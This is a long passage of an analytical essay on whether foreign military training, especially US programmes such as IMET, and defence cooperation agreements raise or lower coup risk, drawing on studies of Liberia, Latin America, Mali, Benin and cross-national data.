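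The best evidence that soldiers can adopt these norms and keep them comes from Liberia. Joyce surveyed 270 soldiers there in December 2017, about 15% of the army. Of the eight groups of recruits, the first three had received the full American training, the next two had received part of it, and the last three had received none because the money had run out. Among the 144 soldiers she did not ask to consider a crisis, those from groups with more American training expressed more support for democracy and human rights, even after controls for education, wealth and rank. Most of that training had ended by 2009, so the difference had lasted at least eight years.

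Recruits did not join in random order, however. Those who volunteered soonest after the war may have had stronger feelings about soldiers who prey on civilians. Liberia was also an unusually favourable case, with a new army, eager recruits and instructors who cared about the subject. Even there, Joyce (2022), in *Rethinking How the United States Trains Foreign Militaries*, reports that support for the norms faded quickly among soldiers with less training. The army did not continue the lessons. When an American team visited the Liberian training base in 2017, it found one working computer and none of the earlier course materials.

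### When civilians order soldiers to harm civilians

In April 1979, several thousand people marched in the Liberian capital, Monrovia, against a proposed increase in the price of rice. President William Tolbert personally ordered soldiers to fire. They obeyed, and more than 40 people died. The United States had been training the Liberian army for 18 years, teaching it both to obey civilians and to respect human rights. Resentment of the order helped bring about the coup that overthrew Tolbert a year later.

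Joyce built her survey around the same conflict. A randomly chosen group of soldiers heard about a strike and street protests over a tariff increase. In the scenario, the police are managing, but the president wants to send a forceful message and orders the army to stop the protests, and the commander refuses. The other soldiers answered a question about peacekeeping instead. All the soldiers then rated, from 1 to 4, how much they agreed that the military should put the people's security above the government's.

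In Joyce's draft, the story lowered average support for human rights by nearly 0.25 points, whereas American officials would expect it to raise support. The drop is about what would result if one soldier in four answered one point lower. The share of soldiers who prioritized cohesion, the bonds that let an army act as one, doubled. Support for democracy and opposition to army rule did not change significantly. *Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce 2022), the published version of the study, reports that the results were strongest among soldiers with more US training.

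This is a problem for the rival argument, because the soldiers who most supported the norms in calm conditions were also the ones whose support fell under pressure. Joyce's explanation is that training also builds cohesion. When two norms conflict, a soldier no longer follows either without thinking. He starts to weigh costs, and keeping the army together then looks both honourable and safe.

The comparison between trained and untrained soldiers is shaky because only 49 soldiers in the sample had no American training, and only 22 of them heard the story. Trained soldiers also started from a higher level of support, so a larger fall may not have left them less supportive than untrained soldiers. The measure of cohesion is rough too. For soldiers who heard the story, it was the answer that nothing matters "as long as the military follows the commander's orders and sticks together", but for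 the other group it was an answer about carrying out a peacekeeping mission successfully.

That answer is also hard to interpret because the commander in the story has already refused to send troops, so a soldier who follows him spares the protesters. Here cohesion protects human rights but undermines obedience to the president. Under a different commander, the same soldier might have fired. Joyce accepts that cohesion can have either effect, and writes in the Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that cohesive armies may simply commit abuses or launch coups more effectively. The premise that officers act on the norm in a crisis is therefore the weakest of the four, although a soldier's survey answer may differ from what he would do in the street.

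### A professional army left to run itself

American courses teach a theory of how to keep soldiers out of politics. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called it objective control in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Civilians decide on policy and let the army run its own professional affairs, such as training, discipline and promotion, and in return the army stays out of politics. In theory, the bargain holds because officers who take pride in a demanding profession see politics as outside their job.

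Objective control is more attractive than coup-proofing because, in theory, it gives a president an army that is both effective and loyal. If he instead fills the army with relatives and splits it into rival units, he may be safer from his officers, but the army fights badly.

Foreign officers may absorb the professional identity taught in training more readily than the obedience to civilians that is meant to go with it. Savage and Caverley argue in War on the Rocks that the norm these officers are most likely to pick up is one they already like, which is a professional identity separate from their own government. In the United States that identity exists alongside strong courts, an elected legislature and a long habit of military obedience to civilians. An officer who takes it home to a country without these may conclude that he serves the nation and owes little to the politicians in office.

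Alfred Stepan, a political scientist who studied Brazil, turned this into a general objection. Brazilian officers preparing to fight insurgents at home began to study inflation, land reform and education as military problems, because discontent over them could feed a revolt. As the officers became more expert, they lost respect for the civilians in charge, and in 1964 they took over the government. Stepan argued that professional pride helped draw them into politics.

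A defender of Huntington can fairly reply that the problem was what the Brazilians studied, and that an army trained to fight foreign enemies would have had no reason to hold views on land reform. But this is little help to most countries that receive norms training, because their main enemies are at home. Another reply, that officers who seize power were never truly professional, makes the theory impossible to test. Huntington himself accepted that, outside established democracies, officers who think of themselves as more professional are more tempted to intervene.

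Better teaching could even add to the temptation to stage a coup. Savage and Caverley cite an internal study at the US National Defense University in which foreign students' opinion of human rights in their own countries fell significantly. The students had apparently learned something true about their governments, which they then went home to serve.

### An elected president cancels elections

Suppose a colonel has spent a year at an American war college, where he learned to obey civilians and defend democracy. He now commands the brigade in his country's capital. The elected president cancels next month's election, blaming an insurgency. Parliament objects, and the constitutional court has not yet ruled.

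Under the norm of civilian control, the colonel should keep obeying lawful orders, because the president is the elected head of the armed forces and his term has not ended. The colonel may object in private, or resign. But once the term ends, the norm no longer settles whom the colonel should obey, because the president, the speaker of parliament and the court may all claim to be the lawful civilian authority.

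Defending democracy requires more of the officer. At the least, he should refuse to help the president, for instance by declining to seize ballot papers. On a stronger reading, he should remove the president and hold the election himself. But then an unelected officer would decide when the country votes and who may stand, and he might find reasons to delay the vote.

Respect for human rights guides the officer only once somebody is in danger. If the president orders him to clear crowds with gunfire, he should refuse. Objective control would keep him in barracks throughout, but this still affects the outcome. An idle army helps the president if the police can hold the streets alone, and the protesters if they cannot. Concern for cohesion would lead him to find out what the other commanders intend and do the same, which makes his choice the coordination game described earlier.

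Refusing a president's order is not a coup attempt, even if the president falls because of it. In Tunisia in 2011, the army withdrew its support from Zine El Abidine Ben Ali and let him fall without turning against civilian control. Removing a president by force is a coup attempt whatever the motive, and is counted as one in the statistics. An officer who fully accepted the lesson about democracy, and removed a president because of it, could therefore appear in the data as evidence that the training had failed.

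The earlier numbers show how the same course can restrain an officer or lead him to attempt a coup. Suppose training makes an attempt worth 0.48 to the colonel, less 0.05 for his reluctance to break the rules. The result, 0.43, is below the 0.45 he places on the status quo, so he does nothing. Then the president cancels the election. Because the colonel has learned to care about elections, he now values the status quo at only 0.40, and he acts. A colleague who never trained abroad and does not mind the cancellation still values an attempt at 0.40 and the status quo at 0.45, so he does not act.

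American instructors could give clearer advice on illegal orders. A US Defense Department textbook cites John Locke for the view that human rights come before governments, and American soldiers must disobey manifestly illegal orders. But US officers told Joyce that they try to avoid the subject with foreign armies, and a defence official described the advice as "54 different answers". Joyce recommends teaching plainly that people come first and governments second. She adds that policymakers may not want this, since it would limit their options when dealing with a friendly government.

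Ranking human rights and civilian control would settle how officers should respond to an order to shoot, but not what they should do when a government cancels an election and has not yet asked them to hurt anyone. Teaching officers to judge when a government has lost its right to obedience comes close to teaching them when to intervene. When Joyce asked two Liberian officers what they would do if human rights and civilian control conflicted, they immediately answered "Egypt". They meant the Egyptian army's 2011 promise not to fire on protesters, not the 2013 coup.

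A colonel given an order of uncertain legality would be in a better position if a court could quickly rule on it, and if the army had its own legal system to protect officers who relied on the ruling. Joyce therefore recommends putting as much effort into institutions as into individual students. Liberia's army still had no working system of military justice in 2017, after more than a decade of American help.

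## Which programmes, courses and units carry the risk

"US training" can mean a year at a war college, an 18-day seminar or a field exercise with special forces. Savage and Caverley's finding of a doubled coup risk comes from only two programmes, IMET and the counterterrorism fellowships. An average effect across such different activities can make harmless courses look dangerous, or hide a dangerous course among many that have no effect.

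### One programme out of 34

McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel (2022), in *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training*, tested whether the finding extends to other American programmes. They compiled IMTAD-USA, a worldwide dataset covering 1999 to 2016. The United States ran 34 programmes with more than 2.3 million trainees in those years, according to a summary by Inkstick Media, a foreign policy publisher. More than half of the trainees were in country-wide programmes in Iraq and Afghanistan, and excluding those programmes leaves 971,054.

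A regression with a single term for training assumes that every programme has the same effect. Separate terms allow the effects to differ:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × IMET + *b*₂ × other training + …

When McLauchlin and colleagues repeated the earlier coup analysis with their own data, International Military Education and Training (IMET) still had a strong positive association with coup attempts. They found no association for any other programme they tracked. IMET makes up a small fraction of American training, so most trainees attend programmes with no known link to coups. Seymour and McLauchlin's 2020 essay reported no link between US training in general and coups, a conclusion that therefore needs an exception for IMET.

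The result contradicts Savage and Caverley's prediction that programmes with less teaching on civilian control would show a stronger association with coups than IMET, because the other programmes show no association. If tactical skill were the main way that training leads to coups, courses for infantry and special forces should be linked to coups at least as strongly as IMET. Prestige fits the result better, since a long staff course confers more of it than a short tactical one.

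Failing to find an association is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose IMET had an odds ratio of 2, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.3, and another programme had an odds ratio of 1.5, with a range of 0.8 to 2.8. Only IMET's result would be statistically significant, because only its range excludes 1. But the two ranges overlap so much that the programmes could easily have the same effect. Real associations are easiest to miss for small programmes. The data also end in 2016, before the wave of African coups that began in 2020.

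### What could set IMET apart

IMET may stand out because it selects future leaders. The Pentagon's Regional Centers for Security Studies also teach the kind of senior officer most likely to be involved in a coup, as Inkstick Media points out, but McLauchlin and colleagues found no association between those centres and coups. Seniority alone therefore cannot explain the result for IMET. However, IMET also takes junior officers, such as Mali's Captain Sanogo, and a government may choose different people for a policy seminar than for a long course at a military school.

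The length of the course may matter too. Courses at the Regional Centers usually last weeks, whereas IMET can pay for courses that last a year. If an army treats the longer course as a sign that an officer will become a general, it may give graduates better commands, along with the troops and contacts that a plot requires. IMET would then raise the risk of a coup even if its students learned nothing. To check this, researchers would need to compare graduates' careers with those of similar officers who stayed at home, but they rarely have the records.

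Chance is a less convincing explanation, because Savage and Caverley had already singled out IMET before McLauchlin and colleagues compared it with the rest. Without that earlier finding, chance would be harder to dismiss. If 34 programmes had no effect on coups and each test had a one in 20 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 83%. The two studies overlap from 1999 to 2009, however, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first.

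A lack of ethics lessons does not explain the pattern either. The Nation reports that after Sanogo's coup in 2012, General Carter Ham, then head of US Africa Command, said American trainers had focused on tactics and technical skills and spent too little time on values. Yet Sanogo had trained under IMET, which emphasises values more than most programmes. Inkstick Media concludes that teaching democratic norms in the classroom is probably a "pipe dream". That conclusion goes too far, because the coup data do not measure what officers learned, and the influence officers gain from training could outweigh any new reluctance to seize power.

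### Assistance in Africa

The association between IMET and coups may be less robust than it looks. Watts, Johnston and colleagues (2018) studied American security assistance in *Building Security in Africa*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They also repeated Savage and Caverley's analysis of coups, and Caverley shared data with them. They report that the result appears to depend heavily on how researchers measure IMET and the counterterrorism fellowships.

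Coups are so rare that classifying a few differently can change a study's estimate. Suppose a country sends 40 officers abroad in 2003 and none afterwards, and its army attempts a coup in 2006. A study that looks only at training in the previous year will count this as a coup without training, while one that adds up the previous five years will count it as a coup with training. Savage and Caverley's result, however, held for both yearly and five-year totals.

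In the main part of the RAND study, Watts and colleagues compared total American security assistance, which includes weapons and equipment as well as training, with civil war, terrorism and state repression. They covered every African country except Egypt, from 1946 or independence until 2014. They found no reliable overall relationship after the Cold War. During the Cold War, when the United States gave more to autocratic and corrupt governments, assistance was associated with more civil wars.

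The exception after the Cold War was assistance to countries that hosted United Nations peacekeepers, where it was associated with less renewed conflict, terrorism and repression, even after Watts and colleagues controlled for the effect of the peacekeepers themselves. They suggest that peacekeeping missions bring long commitments, close oversight and regular contact with advisers, which most American assistance lacks. The same kind of assistance may therefore have different effects under different supervision, but the finding rests on a small number of countries, and other donors, such as Britain in Sierra Leone, may deserve some of the credit.

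The absence of an overall effect is weak evidence about any one programme. Equipment costs far more than courses, so a total in dollars mostly measures equipment. If IMET raised the risk of violence and another programme lowered it, the two effects could also cancel out.

American record-keeping makes it hard to separate the programmes. The aid database that Watts and colleagues used assigns peacekeeping money to the country where the mission takes place, so it may list money for the Ugandan or Kenyan army under Somalia. It also leaves out many exercises with American special forces, because the official purpose of these exercises is to train the Americans. IMET has its own clearly labelled account, and it could stand out in such data partly for that reason, since random errors in measuring the other programmes would tend to hide any effect those programmes had. IMTAD-USA should reduce this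 problem because it covers far more training activities than earlier datasets.

### Courses for fighting enemies at home

Different courses at the same school may also have different effects. Scharpf and Savage studied 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas. They found that courses in counterinsurgency (fighting rebels inside the country) increased soldiers' influence over politics, while courses in conventional warfare (fighting another country's army) made civilian control more stable.

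Their design uses the Cuban Revolution. After Fidel Castro took power in 1959, Washington feared that communism would spread through Latin America, and the school turned to counterinsurgency. Scharpf writes in his earlier study of the school that by 1964 it taught every aspect of guerrilla warfare. Events in Cuba had prompted the courses that armies across the region could suddenly take, so it is less likely that the courses appeared because those armies were already powerful and had asked for them.

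The subjects taught included psychological warfare, intelligence collection and interrogation. A soldier who learns to look for the causes of revolt among students, trade unionists and farmers has a reason to watch them and to form opinions about how civilians govern. Stepan gives a similar account of Brazil's officers before the 1964 coup. Preparing to fight a neighbour's army gives soldiers less reason to take an interest in domestic politics.

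Scharpf and Savage measured political influence because soldiers can get what they want without a coup. They may gain cabinet seats, control of the police or a veto over the defence budget. Research that looks only at coups, a habit Scharpf and Savage call "coupism", misses this influence. It can even rank armies' influence in the wrong order, since the most powerful army in a region may not need to stage a coup.

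The plotters' calculation from the earlier sections shows how this happens. Training raised the value of a coup attempt to 0.48, above the 0.45 that the plotters placed on the status quo. Suppose the president notices the danger and gives the army control of the interior ministry, which raises the value of the status quo to 0.50. The officers then don't attempt a coup, so none appears in the statistics, although training has moved part of the government into military hands.

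The design's main weakness is that governments still chose which courses to take. The Cuban Revolution explains why the school offered counterinsurgency courses, but not why some governments took more of them than others. Scharpf found that governments asked for more of these courses after isolated guerrilla attacks. Such attacks also make a government more dependent on its soldiers, so they could increase both the number of courses and the army's influence.

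This objection is weaker against the finding on conventional warfare. Once a guerrilla campaign had grown into a full insurgent war, with at least 1,000 battle deaths, governments mostly chose conventional courses. A war of that size should also increase the army's influence. If conflict explained the whole pattern, conventional courses should therefore have been associated with more military influence, yet Scharpf and Savage found that they stabilised civilian control. However, governments also favoured conventional courses when they wanted to show friendship with Washington, and those governments may already have been more secure.

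Romero and Martin's *Soft Training, Hard Repression* examines individual commanders. It uses differences in where commanders trained at the School of the Americas were posted, in a setting that resembles an experiment. Those commanders weakened democratic institutions and carried out more operations against civilians, including forced disappearances, without doing better against armed groups. The school's manuals contained no explicit instruction to target civilians, so a review of the syllabus might not have revealed the danger.

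### Why governments send soldiers anyway

In Scharpf's account, governments decide separately whether to send anyone for foreign training, which is mainly a matter of diplomacy, and how many courses to take, which depends on the threats they face. His statistical model estimates the two decisions together. Its fullest version covers 1,061 country-years in Latin America, and in about a third of them nobody attended the school.

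Sending a few soldiers for American training helps a government convince Washington that it will remain an ally. Officers who return with American friends and anti-communist views are likely to resist if their president later turns towards Moscow, and might even overthrow him. Keeping them in the army makes it more dangerous for him to change sides, and this risk makes his promise of loyalty more believable.

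Taking more courses increases the number of potential plotters, so governments need another reason to do it, such as a guerrilla attack. Scharpf also found that countries with more counterinsurgency training were less likely to go from isolated attacks to full insurgent war. If this is right, a president under attack faces a trade-off, because the course that helps him contain the rebels also gives his officers more power over him. Romero and Martin found no gain against armed groups, which casts doubt on the benefit. Both results may be correct, since Scharpf compares countries and Romero and Martin compare commanders.

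Where the training takes place could also matter. Scharpf suggests that visiting instructors carry less coup risk than foreign academies, because the government can watch what they teach and ask for lessons suited to its needs. This might help explain why IMET stands out, since it sends many of its students to the United States while other programmes do much of their teaching in the trainees' own country. But hosting instructors is a weaker sign of loyalty to the donor, so a government that wants to impress Washington has a reason to choose foreign academies despite the greater risk.

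### Elite units and Benin's failed coup

Foreign partners often concentrate their help on a few units. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) argues that this can create a force able to act without the rest of the army. An elite counterterrorism unit receives the best equipment and the hardest missions. It takes heavy casualties, which bind its members together, and it comes to see itself as the state's main protector. Meanwhile, the defence ministry, promotion boards and disciplinary system remain weak, so civilians have little control over the unit.

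Their main case is Benin, which had kept its army under civilian control while soldiers seized power elsewhere in the region. As jihadists pushed south from Burkina Faso, the government invested heavily in its Special Forces Group and sent it to fight in the north. On 7 December 2025, members of the group seized the national television station in Cotonou and tried to detain President Patrice Talon. When they failed to detain him, they took senior officers hostage, apparently to force negotiations. Loyal troops defeated them within hours, with help from Nigerian airstrikes and the West African bloc ECOWAS. At least one civilian died.

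The alleged ringleader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, had long-standing ties to elite units and had openly criticised the government's handling of security. On television, the plotters accused the government of corruption and of neglecting soldiers at the front. Political tension had also risen after the electoral commission disqualified the leading opposition candidate from the 2026 presidential election in October and parliament extended the presidential term from five years to seven in November. Elite status may explain why this group thought it could succeed, but battlefield losses and political anger could have turned officers in an ordinary unit against the government too.

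Benin is also weak evidence that American help raises coup risk. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes themselves note that the country received less US security assistance than some of its neighbours. The government made the unit powerful largely through its own decisions, and might have done so without American help. The coup attempt also shows that an elite unit may be unable to take power alone, since the unit seized a television station but could not persuade or force the rest of the army to stand aside.

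Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes see the same pattern in the coups in Mali in 2020 and 2021, Guinea in 2021, Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. These cases make the argument plausible, but they include very different units. The unit in Niger was the presidential guard, the kind of force that rulers often build up to prevent coups. A list of elite units that staged coups also leaves out those that stayed loyal. Seymour and McLauchlin point to Chad, where foreign training for the regime's elite forces may have helped protect it from coups.

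American-trained soldiers in Mali took different sides in 2012. Sanogo led a coup, but according to a US special operations officer whom Watts and colleagues cite, the units that had worked most with American forces fought against the soldiers behind it. Other elite troops with American training and equipment had defected to the Tuareg rebels. How a favoured unit uses its strength seems to depend on its members' loyalties, which training hours do not measure.

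Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes want Washington to make equipment and training conditional on fair promotions and on discipline that also applies to favoured units. These reforms would directly address the imbalance the two describe. The RAND study estimates that programmes to build up defence institutions account for less than 5% of American security assistance in Africa, so there is room to expand them. Their call for more professional military education is harder to support, because IMET already provides it and is the one programme that McLauchlin and colleagues linked to coups.

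### Coup leaders and everyone else who trained abroad

A coup leader's foreign training means little without a denominator, the total number of officers who had the same training.

Suppose an army has 1,000 officers, ten of whom attempt a coup. Six of the ten had trained abroad. Whether training looks dangerous depends on how many of the 1,000 officers had done so:

| Officers trained abroad | Share of trained officers who joined the coup | Share of other officers who joined |
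| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 6 of 300 (2%) | 4 of 700 (0.6%) |
| 600 | 6 of 600 (1%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| 800 | 6 of 800 (0.75%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

In the first army, trained officers were three and a half times as likely as their colleagues to join the plot. In the second they were equally likely, and in the third they were less likely. A journalist who looked only at the ten plotters would not see these differences.

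Foreign courses are so common among successful officers that the second or third army may be more realistic than the first. The leaders of Mali's 2020 coup, for example, had reportedly trained in the United States, Germany, France and Russia. Assimi Goïta, who headed the group, had also regularly taken part in the American-led Flintlock exercises.

Goïta took his course in Germany at the Marshall Center, which is one of the Regional Centers. McLauchlin and colleagues found no association between the Regional Centers and coups. Their finding concerns how often coups follow training across many countries, so his attendance does not contradict it. For the same reason, Sanogo's training under IMET does not prove that IMET causes coups.

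Savage and Caverley avoided looking only at countries that had coups by including those that received training and had none, but they did not follow individual officers. Even a full list of officers would not isolate the effect of training, because armies tend to send their most promising people abroad. The fairest comparison would be between officers who went and equally promising colleagues who narrowly missed a place.

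Researchers lack basic training figures for the coups since 2020. Security Force Monitor, a research group, has built a public database of 255,007 trainings from the US government's annual training reports. In late 2024 it reported that the government was years late in giving Congress two of these reports, which were due to list the foreign forces the United States trained between 2021 and 2023.

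## Foreign supplies that a coup would cut off

Even complete training records would leave out much of what an army receives from abroad. A helicopter squadron, for example, needs spare parts, ammunition and often foreign mechanics for as long as it flies. An officer trained abroad can use his skills in a coup and will keep them however relations with the host country develop, but if he takes power, the parts may stop coming.

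*Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (Rahman, 2026) bases a theory of coup prevention on foreign supplies that a coup would cut off. Rahman agrees with Savage and Caverley that governments cannot easily divert some forms of military help. But while they concluded that such help gives the army power over the government, Rahman concludes that it gives the army more reason to trust the government and more to lose in a coup.

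The theory concerns defence cooperation agreements, which are treaties for routine military cooperation in which neither side promises to fight for the other. *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)* (Kinne, 2020) lists nearly 2,000 of them from 1980 to 2010. The shortest runs for two years, and nearly half run for ten years or longer. Most cover several activities at once, such as officer training, joint exercises, arms purchases and weapons research, and leave the details to later contracts and yearly plans.

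### Promises to the army

Rulers commonly try to keep soldiers loyal with better pay and weapons, but officers have reason to doubt that these benefits will last. Once a president has replaced the commanders he fears, he can cut the army's budget. Officers who expect this may prefer to stage a coup while they are still strong. The president also has reason to doubt the officers, who can accept more money and later threaten a coup to get still more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because both sides would be better off with a lasting bargain but neither can bind itself to keep one.

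Rahman argues that a defence cooperation agreement makes the government's side of the bargain more believable. Vietnam used an Indian credit line to buy patrol vessels, which no government could turn into housing or gifts for party supporters without losing most of their value. The foreign government also has a stake in the agreement and may object if its partner abandons it. Tokyo and Washington rebuked South Korea when it decided in 2019 to end a pact with Japan.

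An agreement also gives officers more to lose from a coup. Foreign partners deal with a recognised government, which signs the contracts, pays its share and gives foreign trainers diplomatic cover, so soldiers who overthrow that government put the arrangement at risk. Some senior officers also help to run it. For example, India's defence secretary and a senior Bangladeshi officer co-chair annual talks under their countries' agreement.

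"Fungible" has a narrower meaning in the point about patrol vessels than in Savage and Caverley's work. If a government would have bought the ships anyway, foreign credit frees its own money for other uses, as the donated trucks did in the earlier example. The army gains only if it receives more than the government would otherwise have given it.

Arms imports offer some evidence that signing a defense cooperation agreement increases an army's foreign supplies. *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network* (Kinne 2018) compares pairs of countries before and after they signed one, and finds more arms trade, joint exercises and peacekeeping afterwards. Rahman estimates that arms imports rise fivefold on average. But a country that buys more from a new partner may buy less from an old one, so trade between two countries can grow much faster than the total supplies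 of the importing country's army.

### Agreements and coup attempts in 160 countries

Rahman tested the theory on 160 countries from 1980 to 2010, using Kinne's list of agreements and Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt. The odds of an attempt in countries with at least one agreement in force were less than half those in countries with none. The same was true among developing countries alone.

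Each further agreement was associated with a smaller reduction in coup risk than the one before. Once a country had about eight to ten, the effect of one more was no longer statistically significant. The first few agreements may meet the army's most urgent needs, or countries with ten agreements may rarely face coups anyway, which leaves little risk to reduce.

The regressions control for income, democracy, past coups and membership of a defence alliance. In fuller versions, Rahman added military spending, the size of the army, foreign threats, civil war and the presence of excluded ethnic groups with relatives across the border. The result held with these controls added.

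Alliances had no consistent association with coup attempts, and where there was one, it was with more attempts. Rahman takes this as evidence against a rival explanation, that plotters hold back for fear that a foreign power will rescue the president. If that explanation were right, alliances should deter coups better than agreements about training and spare parts. But this is a weak test, because most alliances concern attacks by other states, and plotters may not expect an ally to fight the president's own army. The result fits the supply argument better, because fewer than 15% of alliances require any peacetime contact between the two armed forces, so a coup would often put little at risk.

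Savage and Caverley's finding that other US military aid made little difference to coups need not contradict Rahman's. They measured money from one donor, whereas Rahman counted treaties with any partner, and Kinne had left out deals that consist solely of military aid. The theory also depends on what officers expect to receive, and they can predict supplies five years ahead better from a ten-year agreement than from a yearly grant.

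The agreements in Rahman's study provide a bundle of benefits that usually includes training, so the halved coup odds associated with them already reflect any harm done by the courses they include. Multiplying that figure by the doubling that Savage and Caverley associate with American courses would suggest that the two cancel out, but it would count some training twice.

### Whether safer countries sign more agreements

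The most serious doubt about Rahman's result is that governments with little to fear from their armies may sign more agreements. Sweden, for example, signed one with South Korea in 2009, when it was already at very little risk of a coup. Looking only at developing countries removes many such cases, but governments in those countries also differ in how much they have to fear from their armies.

Rahman replies that coup-prone countries also sign agreements. By 2010 about 80 democracies and 60 autocracies had at least one, and Pakistan, Egypt and Bangladesh had several each. So a history of coups does not shut a country out, but it can still sign later, or with fewer partners, because others consider its government insecure.

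Kinne gives reasons to expect this. In his account, governments look for partners that are rich, politically similar and trustworthy, and they worry whether a partner can meet its obligations. A government that might soon fall is a poor choice for a ten-year weapons project. Controls for income, democracy and past coups only partly capture this judgement.

*Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies* (McWard and Yoon, 2024) finds that, under some conditions, non-democratic governments that engage in coup-proofing are less likely to gain allies. An army weakened by coup-proofing is less useful to a partner. If partners are also reluctant to sign defence cooperation agreements with such governments, the rulers most worried about coups will have fewer agreements, and the agreements will seem to protect against coups more than they do.

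Rahman's main statistical model does not solve this problem. It gives each country its own baseline risk of a coup, but it assumes that this baseline is unrelated to the other variables. Those variables include the number of agreements the country signs, which may be related to its baseline risk.

To get around this problem, Rahman used an instrumental variable, something that changes how many agreements a country signs but doesn't otherwise affect coups. He used the number of agreements that neighbouring countries had signed, with a one-year delay and more weight for closer neighbours. A president's quarrel with his generals should hardly affect what the neighbours sign. Kinne found that agreements spread through networks, because governments learn whom they can trust from other countries' agreements. With this instrument, agreements were still associated with fewer coup attempts.

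The weak point is the assumption that neighbours' agreements affect coups in no other way. A calmer region may lead governments to sign more agreements and may also make coups rarer. In eastern Europe in the 1990s, the hope of joining NATO gave countries a reason to sign agreements with its members, to show where they stood, and gave their officers a reason to stay out of politics. Rahman controls for alliances and foreign threats, which accounts for some of these other influences but probably not all.

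A further check, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in coup attempts after a country signs an agreement with the change over the same years in countries that had not yet signed one. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between safe and unsafe countries. Rahman found fewer coup attempts after signing, and no sign that coup attempts in the two groups had been diverging during the 30 years before. This is the best evidence in the study, but governments choose when to sign, and they may do so just after they have brought the army under control. By 2010 about 140 countries had an agreement, which left few without one for comparison.

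Argentina, one of Rahman's examples, shows how hard it is to tell from the timing whether foreign agreements keep an army out of politics. In the 1990s, under President Carlos Menem, the country signed agreements with the United States, Spain, Italy and others. Its officers gained access to foreign courses, modern equipment and a respected role in United Nations peacekeeping, and the army stayed out of politics. But the army had lost the Falklands War in 1982, and loyal troops had crushed its last uprising in December 1990. The agreements may have helped keep officers content after the government had already established control over the army.

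Agreements probably lower the risk of a coup somewhat, since several methods with different weaknesses produce the same result. They probably lower it by less than half, because most of the remaining problems would make the effect look larger than it is.

### Patrons that help rulers control the army

In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), the political scientist Adam Casey examined all the autocratic regimes that had a great-power patron (an outside state they relied on for money, arms or recognition) between 1946 and 2010. Soviet support reduced their risk of collapse, but American, British and French support had no association with how long they survived. Casey says in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024) that people often assume foreign aid props up certain autocrats. His evidence supports that assumption only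 for Soviet support.

Casey attributes the difference to coup prevention. The Soviet Union made its clients adopt effective methods, which in communist states usually included party officials posted alongside commanders, informers from the security police, and armed units outside the army's control. The Western powers gave no comparable help, so their clients remained vulnerable to coups by their own officers.

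Controls of this kind lower the plotters' chance of success. In the running example, if informers and rival units cut the trained officers' chance from 0.6 to 0.4, the value of an attempt falls from 0.48 to 0.32. The status quo is still worth 0.45 to the officers, so they do nothing.

The result is a problem for Rahman's argument because Western clients also received weapons and parts that they could not easily replace. If the prospect of losing supplies deters coups, Western support should have protected these clients too. One likely reason it did not is that plotters often expected to keep the supplies. During the Cold War, an anti-communist junta could reasonably expect Washington to keep arming it. American military support for South Vietnam, for example, continued and then grew after generals overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963.

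Casey studied only dictatorships and whether they survived, while Rahman included democracies and counted coup attempts. Most of the agreements Rahman studied also date from after the Cold War, when patrons had less need of friendly juntas.

It is hard to tell how much Soviet methods helped Soviet clients survive. Several clients in eastern Europe had Soviet troops stationed there, which would have discouraged plotters. Elsewhere, ruling parties that had won power in a revolution or civil war had often built the army themselves and filled it with loyal officers before Soviet advisers arrived. Casey's finding is firmer for Western clients, for whom large amounts of support did not bring longer survival.

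Rulers can also use foreign support to do their own coup-proofing. The political scientist Andrew Boutton has argued that military aid lets weak rulers do this, though it often leads to more violence. A president who is sure of his patron's support can risk purging popular commanders or pushing a rival ethnic group out of the army. The people he removes can no longer stage a coup from within the army, but they can start a rebellion. Coup attempts would then become rarer while the risk of civil war grew.

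Rahman and Boutton give different reasons why foreign support might reduce coups, and a fall in coup attempts is consistent with both. If Rahman is right, officers hold back because they are satisfied, and their pay and prospects should improve after an agreement. If Boutton's account applies, dismissals should rise and power should shift to units the ruler trusts.

### When trained officers have something to lose

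Training can raise coup risk and supplies can lower it in the same army, because training improves the plotters' chance of success and supplies make the status quo worth more to them. Suppose the government in the running example instead signs an agreement that brings helicopters, ten years of parts and places on peacekeeping missions. The trained officers' chance of success is still 0.6 and an attempt is still worth 0.48, but the value of the status quo rises from 0.45 to 0.55, so they leave the government in place. They would attempt a coup only if their chance of success were above about 0.69.

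This assumes that a successful coup would end the supplies. If the plotters expect to keep them, success might be worth 0.9 instead of 0.8, and an attempt would be worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. They would still hold back, but a 0.62 chance of success would change their minds. Most of the protection against a coup in this example therefore comes from the expected cut-off.

Some soldiers also care less about foreign supplies than the theory implies. Mali's military government ended its defence agreement with France in 2022, and Burkina Faso's expelled French special forces in 2023. Rahman cites both cases to show how damaging it is to break an agreement, since each country lost foreign help. But the cases also show that officers in power may accept that loss, for example because they resent the partner or expect to find another.

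New equipment can make a coup easier, because helicopters and secure radios are useful for seizing a capital as well as for fighting rebels. If they raise the chance of success to 0.7, a coup attempt is worth 0.56, slightly more than the status quo, so the officers go ahead despite the agreement. In Rahman's formal model, a stronger army still prefers civilian rule if the benefits are large enough and the government keeps its promises. The more the equipment would help a plotter, the larger those benefits must be.

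The benefits must also reach the officers who might plot a coup. Peacekeeping does this well because soldiers take turns serving and earning allowances. Bangladesh sends about 6,000 a year, and more than 180,000 have served over three decades. A new fighter jet does much less for an infantry captain whose men are short of ammunition. If the status quo is still worth 0.45 to him, he will act at 0.48 while his generals hold back at 0.55. Agreements should therefore be better at preventing coups by senior commanders than at preventing the coups "from below" that Albrecht and colleagues describe.

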